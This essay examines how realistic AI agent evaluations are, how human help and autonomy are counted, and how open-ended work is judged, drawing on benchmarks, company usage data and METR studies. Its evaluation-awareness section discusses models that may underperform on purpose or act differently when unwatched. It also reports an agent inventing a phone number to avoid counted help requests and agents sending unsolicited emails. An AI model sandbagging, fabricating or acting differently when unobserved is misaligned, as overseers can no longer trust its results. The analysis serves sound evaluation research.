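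## What separates a real setting from a simulated one

A language model simulates the customers in τ-bench, so nobody loses money when an agent refunds the wrong order. Researchers often call tasks in such settings "real-world", a phrase with at least three meanings.

"Real-world" can mean that the tasks come from real work, as in GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional assignments. A kiosk benchmark would be real-world in this sense if it gave the system a real shop's sales records and asked for next week's order, even if no wholesaler ever received the order. The term can also mean that the software resembles what people use at work. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) has "real-world tasks" in its subtitle, but its agents work on copies of email, banking and team-chat sites that have no real customers. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) tests its scaffold for "real-world tasks" on the same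 copies. Finally, the term can mean that the system's actions reach real people, which a real setting requires.

Tasks described as coming from real work may come from it only indirectly. A small group of trained annotators devised about 90% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0. They learned each field from tutorials, documentation and their own experiments with the software, and took ideas from Reddit discussions and their own jobs. Interviews with practitioners produced good tasks, but Yuan and colleagues found the interviews too expensive to conduct on a large scale.

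### Features that make a setting real

Five features help to show how real a setting is, and a tester can check each of them separately.

In a real setting, an agent deals with people and organisations that have their own purposes. A real wholesaler can misread an order, demand payment in advance or stop answering, while a simulated one does only what its program or prompt leads it to do. In OSWorld 2.0, a language model plays the user and answers the agent's questions from a fixed set of facts. *LongHorizon-Harness* used Qwen3.7-Plus as the agent, the simulated user and the evaluator, so an agent that asked for clarification was asking a copy of itself, which may understand its questions better than a stranger would.

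In a real setting, mistakes can lose money or have irreversible effects. A tester can check for this by asking whether restarting the test would undo everything. During one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent uploaded a project to a copy of GitLab, a site for sharing code, without noticing that one of the files contained a secret access key. Deleting the copy would remove the leaked key, but on the live site a stranger could have found and used it.

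If the world changes by itself, a plan that was sound on Monday may fail on Thursday. One way to check for this is to ask what would happen if the system did nothing for a day. In the kiosk, the milk would go off and unanswered emails would pile up. Kwa and colleagues note that the environments in METR's software tasks mostly stay the same until the agent acts on them.

When a system isn't limited to a fixed set of actions, it can do things the evaluator never considered, such as asking the florist next door to take in a delivery. It can also cause harm that nobody anticipated.

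Finally, a real setting has rules that come from banks, platforms, laws and physics, not from the evaluator. A real kiosk may have no way to turn a profit, whereas the author of a simulated one can make sure that a good month is possible and has probably built in the ways of achieving it.

A setting can have some of these features without the others. A chess program that plays strangers online has live opponents and rules that no evaluator wrote, but it can only make legal moves. A thermostat uses fuel that costs real money and responds to weather that changes on its own, but it has only two actions and no one to deal with.

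### From copied websites to the open internet

Three recent tests fall at different points between a closed simulation and a live deployment. OSWorld 2.0 gives agents a working desktop and copied websites. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) has agents forecast events while real news articles arrive in their original order. *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts agents into a multiplayer survival game where their actions have lasting effects. The table compares these tests with an agent on the live internet.

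| Feature | OSWorld 2.0 | FutureSim | ASIWorld | Live internet deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live counterparties | A model plays the user | None | Other AI agents and scripted characters | Strangers and companies |
| Irreversible effects | None outside the test | None outside the test | Lasting, but only within the game | Money spent, messages sent |
| Change by itself | New messages in 10 of 108 tasks | News, whenever the agent moves on a day | Continuous for seven hours | Continuous |
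| Set of actions | Most of what a desktop allows | Searching, forecasting and moving on a day | What the game allows, including programs | Whatever its tools and accounts allow |
| Source of the rules | Real software and the testers | Real events and the testers | The game's makers | Companies, laws and other people |

Yuan and colleagues run 31 websites themselves because live sites change their layout, block automated visitors and build up histories that nobody can reproduce. Running the sites also lets them set every account balance at the start and check it at the end. In one task, the agent must file an expense claim by finding receipts in an email account, matching them with bank records and asking the user about an inconsistency. A new email may arrive partway through and change what the claim should contain.

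A skilled person needs about 1.6 hours for the median task. Each task has 27 checkpoints on average, which the testers apply to the final state of the computer and websites. The partial score is the share of points an agent earns on each task, averaged across all 108 tasks. The binary score counts only tasks with full marks. An agent that meets 24 of 25 equally weighted checkpoints gets 96% on the partial score for that task and zero on the binary score.

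When *OSWorld 2.0* came out in June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 20.6% on the binary measure and 54.8% on the partial one. None of the models compared by task length fully completed any task that takes people more than 163 minutes. By 23 November, Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort led Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the benchmark, with 44.33% on the binary measure and 77.67% on the partial one. These scores imply that it earned about 60% of the points, on average, on the tasks it didn't complete, though a partly completed task may be of little use to someone who needs, for example, an expense claim filed.

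Claude Opus 5 leads the next model, Muse Spark 1.3, by about five percentage points on the binary score. This lead is hard to interpret because a second Claude Opus 5 entry with the same listed settings scores only 31.43%, and Snorkel AI doesn't explain the difference. GPT-6 Astra has no entry, so current systems may be capable of more than the leaderboard's top score.

In FutureSim, agents forecast the answers to 330 questions about events between January and March 2026. They can search a fixed collection of more than seven million news articles, but only those published up to the current simulated date. Goel and colleagues built their own collection because they found problems with the date filters of online search services that could have revealed later events to the agents. GPT-5.5 did best. The answer it rated most likely was correct for 25% of the questions.

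In the replay, an agent can't affect the events it forecasts. This keeps the replay accurate, because if an agent could write to a minister or buy shares, the testers would have to invent what happened next. But it also leaves out much of what running a shop involves. The kiosk system has to predict how many drinks it will sell, and the price it sets affects those sales. The agent also controls when each simulated day begins. In early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models made forecasts on the first day and then skipped ahead, until the researchers added instructions that encouraged them to update their forecasts.

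The game world in ASIWorld doesn't pause while agents decide what to do. Lin and colleagues put 14 agents, each built on a different model, in one new game world for seven hours. The agents had to find food, make equipment, build shelters and fight monsters, without web search or human advice. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 48.7 points out of 100, and Claude Opus 5 came second with 47.6. Claude Opus 5.5 defeated two of the game's most powerful monsters but built no shelter, while Claude Opus 5 built a complete shelter with a lock but defeated none of those monsters, so their ranking depends on how the game's makers weighted the activities. Lin and colleagues ran the comparison only once and say that it needs repeating.

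The makers' rules also affect the consequences of mistakes. The game rejected 468 attempts by MiMo-V2.6-Pro to build in unsuitable places before the model found valid ones. Each refusal came with an error message and lost the model little except time. A real landlord would have stopped answering after far fewer requests.

Most agents eventually recovered from errors that the game pointed out, but they often missed things that triggered no message. Five agents built all 37 pieces of a shelter. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra then moved on without fitting a lock, although the lock needs only two pieces of wood and a stone, and the public guide describes it on the same page as the shelter. The game's count of finished pieces reached 37 out of 37 without the lock. A real kiosk often has no count or error message to show that something is missing.

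The other agents in ASIWorld were unscripted, but they barely worked together. They completed one trade, two units of cloth for one of wood, and formed two parties, neither of which entered a dungeon as a group. They couldn't exchange free text, so how little they cooperated may reflect the game's limits as well as their own.

On the live internet, an agent deals with people who never agreed to take part in a test. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes AI Village, a project in which several agents pursue open-ended goals together. Its agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Goel and colleagues regard live deployments, such as the office shop that Anthropic had its model Claude run, as the most realistic kind of test. But these deployments are slow and expensive, can raise safety concerns, and can't give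 every model exactly the same conditions. They are also hard to repeat, because a later agent can find more online, perhaps including an account of how an earlier agent did the same task.

### The five dimensions of an open-world evaluation

Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks need to be complemented by what they call open-world evaluations. They place evaluations on a scale from single questions, through open-ended chat and agent benchmarks, to open-world evaluations, and use five dimensions to decide where a test belongs.

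Openness concerns whether the test takes place among live users, services or platforms. Complexity and duration concern whether the task would take people days or weeks and has many steps that depend on one another. The number of tasks should be small enough for researchers to examine each one closely. Human intervention concerns whether people may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test. The method of evaluation concerns whether researchers rely mainly on a close reading of what the agent did, rather than an average score over many runs.

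OSWorld 2.0 falls on the benchmark side of all five, while a month in a real kiosk, with staff who unlock a frozen account and researchers who read the emails, falls on the open-world side on every one. ASIWorld is harder to place because it follows a single long run in a shared world but takes place inside a game and relies heavily on scores.

No single dimension determines whether a setting counts as real. Kapoor and colleagues concede that some open-world evaluations take place in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the outside world. In one of their examples, Claude Plays Pokémon, Claude plays a video game. In another, Claude agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Each is a single long task with some human help, and researchers judged it by examining the work closely.

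This stretches the term, since Kapoor and colleagues also describe open-world evaluations as running "in real-world settings", and a closed-off game is not a real setting in the ordinary sense. Both examples do resemble real settings in one way, because the evaluators didn't write the rules of Pokémon or the code of Linux, which existed long before the test. A compiler that misreads the Linux code fails, regardless of what the evaluators want. But neither example tests whether an agent can deal with a supplier who stops answering.

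Four of the five dimensions describe the task and how researchers study it, so an evaluation can count as open-world without any of its actions reaching another person. The human intervention dimension also conflicts with the criterion for agency, because allowing people to help makes a test more open-world, but a system that needs their help shows less agency. Anyone who cites an open-world evaluation as evidence of agency therefore has to report how open-world the test was separately from how much help the system received.

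### How much the setting changes the score

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much the messiness of real work lowers AI agents' success. They gave each of METR's longer tasks one point for every factor that applied from a list of 16, such as whether the environment changes by itself, whether an early mistake can permanently reduce the score, and whether the agent has to coordinate with others in real time. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

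Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length alone would predict. Each extra point of messiness lowered success by roughly 8.1%, and messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained. If this trend stayed linear, going from the average task to one with 15 points would eliminate nearly all success, but METR had no tasks that messy to test this. Kwa and colleagues also chose messiness factors they expected to cause trouble for current models, which probably makes the relationship look stronger than it is.

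AI systems seem to have improved as quickly on messier tasks as on cleaner ones. Between January 2023 and May 2025, their success rate on tasks that take people less than an hour rose by 40 percentage points for both groups. This is some evidence that progress on METR's tasks extends to less tidy work. But even the messier tasks were tidy compared with running a kiosk, so AI systems may not improve at the same rate there.

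A messier setting can make a task harder for people but easier for an AI system. In a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of documents, METR replaced the file names with meaningless ones and gave less information about where to look. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned an "AR report", but the document was called "ARA report", so o1 often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. When the instructions left out the phrase, it searched more widely.

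Real settings also contain obstacles that have little to do with the ability under test. An agent capable of doing a task may still fail because it runs into a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep software out), exceeds a limit on requests or gets stuck on a badly designed form. Kapoor and colleagues argue that low benchmark scores can reflect such obstacles rather than a lack of ability.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. They concluded that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, either because the agent had succeeded or because the task was broken. AssistantBench sends agents to the live web, and five of the 23 failures they examined from it came from broken tasks. In one, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA from Google. They found no wrong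 verdicts among 24 failures on WorkArena, where a program checks records in business software.

Simulated settings have faults of their own. In one OSWorld task, the agent had to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. On WebArena, which uses copied websites, the scoring program rejected acceptable work in five of 23 failures, the same share as the broken tasks on AssistantBench. These samples are small, and Dong and colleagues examined only recorded failures, so they couldn't tell how often agents passed when they should have failed.

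A CAPTCHA is incidental to a test of whether a model can find a suitable restaurant, but not to a test of whether a system can run an errand alone. There it is one of the obstacles that make the setting real, and a system that can't get past it hasn't finished the errand. However, websites use CAPTCHAs to exclude software regardless of its ability, so a system stopped by one may lack permission more than ability. An evaluator could report both how far the system got alone and how far it got after a person solved the puzzle.

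### When a system recognises a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that someone is testing it, which is called evaluation awareness. A simulated setting can contain many clues that it is artificial, such as a bank with three customers or a shopkeeper who answers every email within a second. Kapoor and colleagues cite work by Anthropic, OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo that documents evaluation awareness in successive generations of models.

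The researchers nevertheless decided to tell their agent that it was being evaluated. Capable models are increasingly likely to work this out anyway, and future agents may read about the tests because the researchers publish them. A model that guesses it is being tested may also behave differently from one that knows, so hiding the test doesn't guarantee natural behaviour.

Kapoor and colleagues think that evaluation awareness mainly threatens tests of alignment, which measure whether a model will behave as people intend. If the kiosk system refuses to mislead a customer about a recalled snack, it might be because it wouldn't mislead anyone, or because it suspects that the customer is a tester. The refusal looks the same either way, but the system may behave differently in a shop that nobody is watching, depending on its reason. By contrast, a system that correctly balances a month of accounts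 has shown that it can do so, whether or not it believed the shop was real.

This argument applies only to successes. A model that recognises a test might do badly on purpose, or try less hard because it thinks nothing is at stake, so its failure wouldn't prove that it lacked the ability. Knowing the terms of a test can also change how a model does the work. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that an agent that published an app on Apple's App Store may have invented a phone number partly because they had told it they would count avoidable requests for help.

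A model that knows it is being tested can still show its ability by finishing a long task. But its success may not show what it pursues, or how much of its ability it normally applies, because it may behave differently when it thinks no one is watching.

A real setting gives a model fewer clues that suggest a simulation, but the model can still mistake a real shop for a test, and it may treat customers worse if it believes they are imaginary. Evaluators can also be wrong about the setting. In 2026, several tests they believed were sealed reached real organisations.

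## Measuring how much people helped

A count of interventions leaves out the work people do before a run starts and after it ends. When an AI system runs a shop, real or simulated, someone first chooses the task and writes the instructions, engineers build the scaffold, and the company gives the system a bank account and an inbox. During the month, people may approve payments or rescue the system when it gets stuck. Afterwards, someone has to check whether the shop really made money.

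### One month, counted four ways

The table gives an invented record of the human work behind one month in the kiosk.

| Where people worked | In the kiosk | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying the task | The owner picks a site and writes two pages about local customers | 3 hours |
| Building the scaffold | Engineers write the ordering tools and the memory | 40 hours |
| Granting access | The owner opens accounts with a bank and a wholesaler | 2 hours |
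| Approving steps | A manager approves 30 payments | 1 hour |
| Rescuing a stuck run | Staff unlock a frozen account and point out that the cola is selling below cost | 30 minutes |
| Checking the result | A bookkeeper goes through the accounts | 2.5 hours |

A company that counts only rescues can report two interventions in 1,200 steps, which means the system took 99.8% of its steps without help. If approvals count too, there were 32 interventions, or about one a day. In total, people spent 49 hours on a task that takes a practised shopkeeper 16 hours. That total falls to 9 hours if the company leaves out the time spent on the scaffold, which it can use again in other kiosks.

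Comparing the system with the shopkeeper helps in choosing between these counts. She would also need a site, a bank account and perhaps the owner's signature on large payments, so needing them doesn't make a system less independent than she is. But she wouldn't need a scaffold, or a colleague to tell her that she was selling cola at a loss. METR follows a similar principle in its tests, usually giving the people it times the same instructions and tools as the AI agents.

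Counting interventions also treats them all as equal. The message about the cola took a minute to write and may have kept the month from failing, while the 30 approvals changed nothing if the manager would never have refused. To measure how much an intervention mattered, a tester would have to run the month again without it, which is possible in a simulation that can restart from a saved point but not in a real shop. In real settings, it is more practical to record how far the system got before anyone first stepped in.

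People can also help by changing the scaffold instead of intervening during the run. After the first month, an engineer might add a rule that blocks any price below cost. In the second month nobody needs to mention the cola, and the number of rescues falls from two to one, although the model is no better at setting prices. Fewer interventions are therefore evidence of a more capable model only if the scaffold stayed the same.

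### A scale based on the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without user involvement. Their scale has five levels, based on what the user still has to do, and the table applies them to the kiosk. The table's descriptions of the top two levels follow *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the scale in its scheme for rating the risks of companies' own agents.

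| User's role | Division of work | In the kiosk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user directs everything and the agent acts on command | The owner runs the shop and has the system draft emails |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and act, and the user can take over at any time | The owner sets prices while the system orders stock |
| 3. Consultant | The agent leads, but asks for expertise and preferences | The system runs the shop and asks which snacks sell well locally |
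| 4. Approver | The agent needs the user only to approve specified risky actions | The system asks before any payment over $200 |
| 5. Observer | The agent acts alone and the user can only monitor it | The owner watches the bank balance |

Feng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy. At the first level, the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports while the user does the research. At the second, the user edits the agent's plan, does the data analysis and decides what to do when the agent runs into a paywall. At the third, the agent plans and carries out the research but asks the user which literature to explore further. The agent has the same model, tools and computer at every level.

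Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. A weak agent can have a lot if its task is simple, such as one that can only use a calculator but processes large numbers of sums in the background without supervision. They describe that agent as having high autonomy and low agency. A company could likewise set its kiosk system to the fifth level from the start, and the system could still go bankrupt within days. The level describes how much help the design allows for, so it counts towards the criterion only if the result is also good.

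The user in this scale can also be another AI system. Suppose a second model reviews every order the kiosk system places and rejects the bad ones. The kiosk system then has an approver, but no person is helping. An evaluator testing whether AI can run the shop without people should treat the two models as one system, while an evaluator testing only the kiosk system should count the second model's corrections as help.

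Level numbers from different scales aren't interchangeable. Among the scales that Lassiter and Bent compare, the one by Meredith Morris and colleagues describes the AI's role instead of the user's. Its second level is "AI as a consultant" and its third is "AI as a collaborator", whereas in Feng and colleagues' scale the user is a collaborator at level two and a consultant at level three. Another scale runs from systems that can do a single automated task to systems that can do all tasks without oversight, so it combines independence with range of tasks. A system that could only run kiosks, but ran them perfectly, would rank low on that scale.

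### How long users leave an agent alone

Data from products show how much independence people give agents in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studies whole sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the interface customers use to build their own agents on Claude. The researchers couldn't link the calls in that sample into sessions. For privacy reasons, they also couldn't inspect the underlying data from either source themselves, so they had Claude classify it.

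In Claude Code, they measured how long each turn lasted, from when Claude began to work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly.

A long turn doesn't always mean the model completed a long task, because the turn may end with a working program, a question or the user pressing stop. A turn's length also depends on the model's speed. Anthropic offers a mode that generates text 2.5 times as fast, which would cut a 45-minute turn to 18 minutes if the model spent the whole turn generating text.

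By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve every action, but users can turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and people with about 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. But experienced users interrupted more, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Whether experienced users appear to help more or less than new ones therefore depends on whether one counts interruptions or approvals.

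Claude also stops by itself. On the most complex tasks it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%). In 11% of cases it asked for approval before acting, and in 12% it needed a password or some other form of access, which, like a CAPTCHA, shows a lack of permission rather than ability.

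When a system asks a person a question, an evaluator can check whether it already had the information and the authority to decide. The kiosk system could find the number of cans in a crate by looking at the invoice, but only the owner can say whether they object to selling energy drinks to teenagers. Counting every question as a failure of autonomy would reward a system for guessing.

Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This suggests that Claude Code achieved more with less help. But the intervention average isn't limited to sessions with the hardest tasks, so those tasks may have needed as much help as before. Anthropic was also improving the product during those months.

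Among customers' agents, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may do more of the complex work. The true shares are probably lower, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Claude also couldn't tell whether a person reviewed the work later.

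Anthropic concludes that models could handle more independence than users give them, partly because the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model. Growing trust among users could explain this steady growth, but so could a changing mix of users and tasks. The company warns against comparing its turn lengths directly with METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, because turn length measures how long the model runs, while METR's horizon measures how long tasks take humans.

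### Completion rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's internal success rates are closer to the criterion, because they take into account success, how long the work would take a person, and how much help the agent had, on work that OpenAI's researchers wanted done. OpenAI's November post reports that agents completed 23% of tasks of two to four human hours on their own in March and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rates were 13% and 35%.

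In an earlier post, from September, OpenAI explained that it used an AI agent to classify whether tasks had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. According to Naam, the November post used an updated method.

Leaving out unclear cases can change the success rate considerably. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 28 succeed, 52 fail and 20 are unclear. Without the unclear ones, the success rate is 28 out of 80, or 35%. It would be 28% if they had all failed and 48% if they had all succeeded. Unclear outcomes may also be more common in some kinds of work, such as planning an experiment, than in others, such as fixing a program that either runs or crashes.

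The September post reported success and interventions separately. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* says the November rates cover tasks completed without human intervention. If 40 out of 100 tasks succeed and people intervened in 22 of those, the success rate is 40% when assisted tasks count and 18% when they don't, so figures from the two posts shouldn't be joined into one series.

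Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports 35% for launching training runs, between the 79% for monitoring them and the 25% for writing code that runs finished models. A Russian account, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and testing models. For broader categories, TechRadar gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

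Because of these differences, the overall success rate depends on which tasks researchers delegate. If half the tasks were monitoring and half were code for running models, the rate would be 52%. If monitoring rose to 80% of the tasks, the rate would be 68%, even with no improvement in the agents. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that changes in delegation may explain part of the rise. OpenAI's September post supports this concern, since technical help and monitoring were among the uses that had grown most since January. But according to the post, researchers were also delegating longer and higher-level work, which would tend to lower success rates.

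A researcher can't closely supervise all this work. By October, agents were doing about 46 hours of work per researcher per day, the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays. A researcher who watched them for a full eight-hour day could spend only about ten and a half minutes on each hour of agent work. People may therefore miss errors at the time and correct them later, when nobody counts the correction as an intervention. TechRadar reports that assignments that seem finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to fix.

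People also still choose most of the ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, some described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers working on post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. A completion rate doesn't count this help because it measures only what happens after someone has decided what the agent should do.

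The same distinction affects how long OpenAI's tasks appear to be. In September it announced an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet by October its agents completed only about a third of the four-to-eight-hour tasks by themselves. Both claims can be true, because an agent that gets regular direction can contribute to a much longer project than one that works alone.

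### Do the internal figures refute the benchmark trend?

Naam argues that they refute the forecasts based on the trend. He accepts that METR's charts may be correct about the benchmark, but he disputes extending them to real work, and especially the forecasts for newer models that METR hasn't measured. Forecasters commonly assume that a model's 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In a chart that Naam reproduces, Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours puts the best available models at 30 to 40 hours.

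By contrast, Naam's real-work horizons are nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The gap for OpenAI is a factor of 33, or about five doublings. If real horizons doubled every four months, they would reach the forecasters' current figures in 20 months, and the disagreement would mostly be about dates. So Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply.

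A rough calculation from OpenAI's published rates shows how much this depends on the choice of 80%. The table uses the same kind of two-point curve as before, for both months and both levels of success, with the rates placed at three and six hours.

| | March | October | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 19 months |

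The 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's figure, and it grew slowly. But the 50% horizon doubled in about five months, not much slower than the roughly four months in METR's data. Two points per curve are weak evidence, and the 80% figures are far below two hours, where these data begin. Still, the same rates can support either a large slowdown or almost none, depending on which success level defines the horizon.

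Horizons at high success rates are particularly sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to length. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. If one request in ten is impossible, the 50% horizon falls by less than a quarter, to 93 minutes, but the 80% horizon falls by more than half, to 11 minutes. Naam's adjustment to the OpenAI figure allows for this problem, but the size of the adjustment is a matter of judgement. Errors in the human times can also shorten the 80% horizon.

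The selection of tasks could hide progress as well as exaggerate it. Suppose that in June 80% of delegated tasks are routine, and agents complete 60% of the routine tasks and 10% of the hard ones, for an overall success rate of 50%. By October, agents complete 75% of the routine tasks and 25% of the hard ones, but researchers now trust them with as many hard tasks as routine ones. The overall rate is still 50%, although the agents have improved at both. METR's suite doesn't have this problem within a single version, because every model attempts the same tasks.

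The standard for success also differs between a benchmark and a job. METR's agents have to satisfy a scoring program, while a researcher may reject working code that colleagues can't maintain. This is a real difference in what the agents achieve, so it supports Naam's claim that benchmark hours overstate the work people can hand over. It doesn't show that the agents fail because the tasks are long.

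Interventions could distort the comparison in either direction. METR's agents work alone, but at a company, people step in for many reasons. In Anthropic's study, users interrupted most often to supply missing context or a correction (32%). In 19% of cases, they already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds. Evaluators underestimate what the agent could have done alone if they count those runs as failures, and overestimate it if they miss a correction that someone made in a separate conversation.

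Naam gives strong evidence that a benchmark horizon is not the length of job one can safely delegate. A manager who saw a 30-hour estimate and left an agent alone for a week of work would probably be disappointed. Naam's evidence that real-world progress is much slower is weaker, because it covers a few months at one company whose researchers were changing what they delegated. To settle that question, a company could keep a fixed sample of real assignments, with the original files and instructions, and give it to each new model under the same rules about help.

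### AI as an assistant in Anthropic's research

AI can also speed up a long project considerably without being able to do it alone. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI.

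The speed-up came largely from people using models as research assistants, and human researchers remained in control. METR added that "there are some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

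Employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Even if they were right, their estimates wouldn't show how much of their work the model could do unsupervised. Someone who gets an answer in five minutes instead of an hour is 12 times as fast at that step, but may still have to choose every question and check every answer. The estimates come from informal polls and interviews, and the index rose only about twice as fast, so people may have overestimated the benefit, or other parts of the research may have slowed the index's rise.

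The size of the acceleration is uncertain too. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models reduces the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not.

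Outsiders can't check how METR separated human help from work that AI did alone, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says that much of this redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

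## Judging success on open-ended work

A system that works entirely without help meets the criterion only if the result is good. Some results are easy to check. If the kiosk system has to buy cola at the lowest price, the owner can compare its order with the wholesalers' price lists. A plan for a second kiosk is harder to check, because two good plans might recommend different streets, and a bad plan might still have a budget that adds up, a named site and a sensible opening date.

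Open-ended tasks lack a pass mark because part of the work is working out what counts as a good result. The owner could list every requirement in advance, from the number of passers-by to the longest acceptable walk from the stockroom, and a program could check the plan against her list. But by then she would have done much of the planning herself. METR's researchers accept a similar trade-off in their time-horizon tasks. In a passage Witkin quotes, they write that automatic scoring constrains the format of solutions, which tends to make tasks less open-ended and reduce the need for "sensible value judgments".

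The table applies four ways of judging open-ended work to the plan.

| Method | Who or what decides | When the plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | A program with a fixed list of checks | The costs add up, and the plan names a site and an opening date |
| Expert comparison | People in the same occupation | Experienced shopkeepers like it at least as much as a plan by another shopkeeper |
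| Acceptance | The client, or whoever has to live with the result | The owner would pay for it and use it |
| Verdict of someone who has done the same work | A person who has already tackled the same question | A consultant who spent months planning a kiosk in that town finds it sound |

### Code that passes its tests

Software is good for comparing automatic tests with human judgement because many projects use both. Developers write tests that run the code and check whether it does what it should. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, then decides whether to merge a proposed change into the main version. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench use only the tests.

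METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) compares the two standards on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which couldn't see the tests, passed them 38% of the time, though with so few tasks the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 57%. METR's researchers then read 15 of the agent's submissions and concluded that none could be merged without changes.

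Four of the 15 had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting faults or similar problems, and one didn't correctly do what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, about a third of the time the developers took for a whole task. The agent had therefore done a useful part of the job without finishing it. Better tests would have caught only some of these faults, since it's hard to check automatically whether documentation is clear.

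METR's own staff made those judgements, and the two projects have very high standards. In March, METR (2026) published a larger study in which four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Most of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI system had written each change.

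To find out how consistent the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. The models' adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their adjusted test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

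The maintainers rejected some changes because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and others because the code broke something else or didn't solve the problem. A change that doesn't solve the problem has failed, but whether unconventional code also counts as a failure depends on whether the task was to fix a fault or to produce a fix the project would adopt. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it, so METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of satisfying the maintainers. Letting them revise would probably raise their scores, but an evaluator applying the criterion would have to count a maintainer's comment as help.

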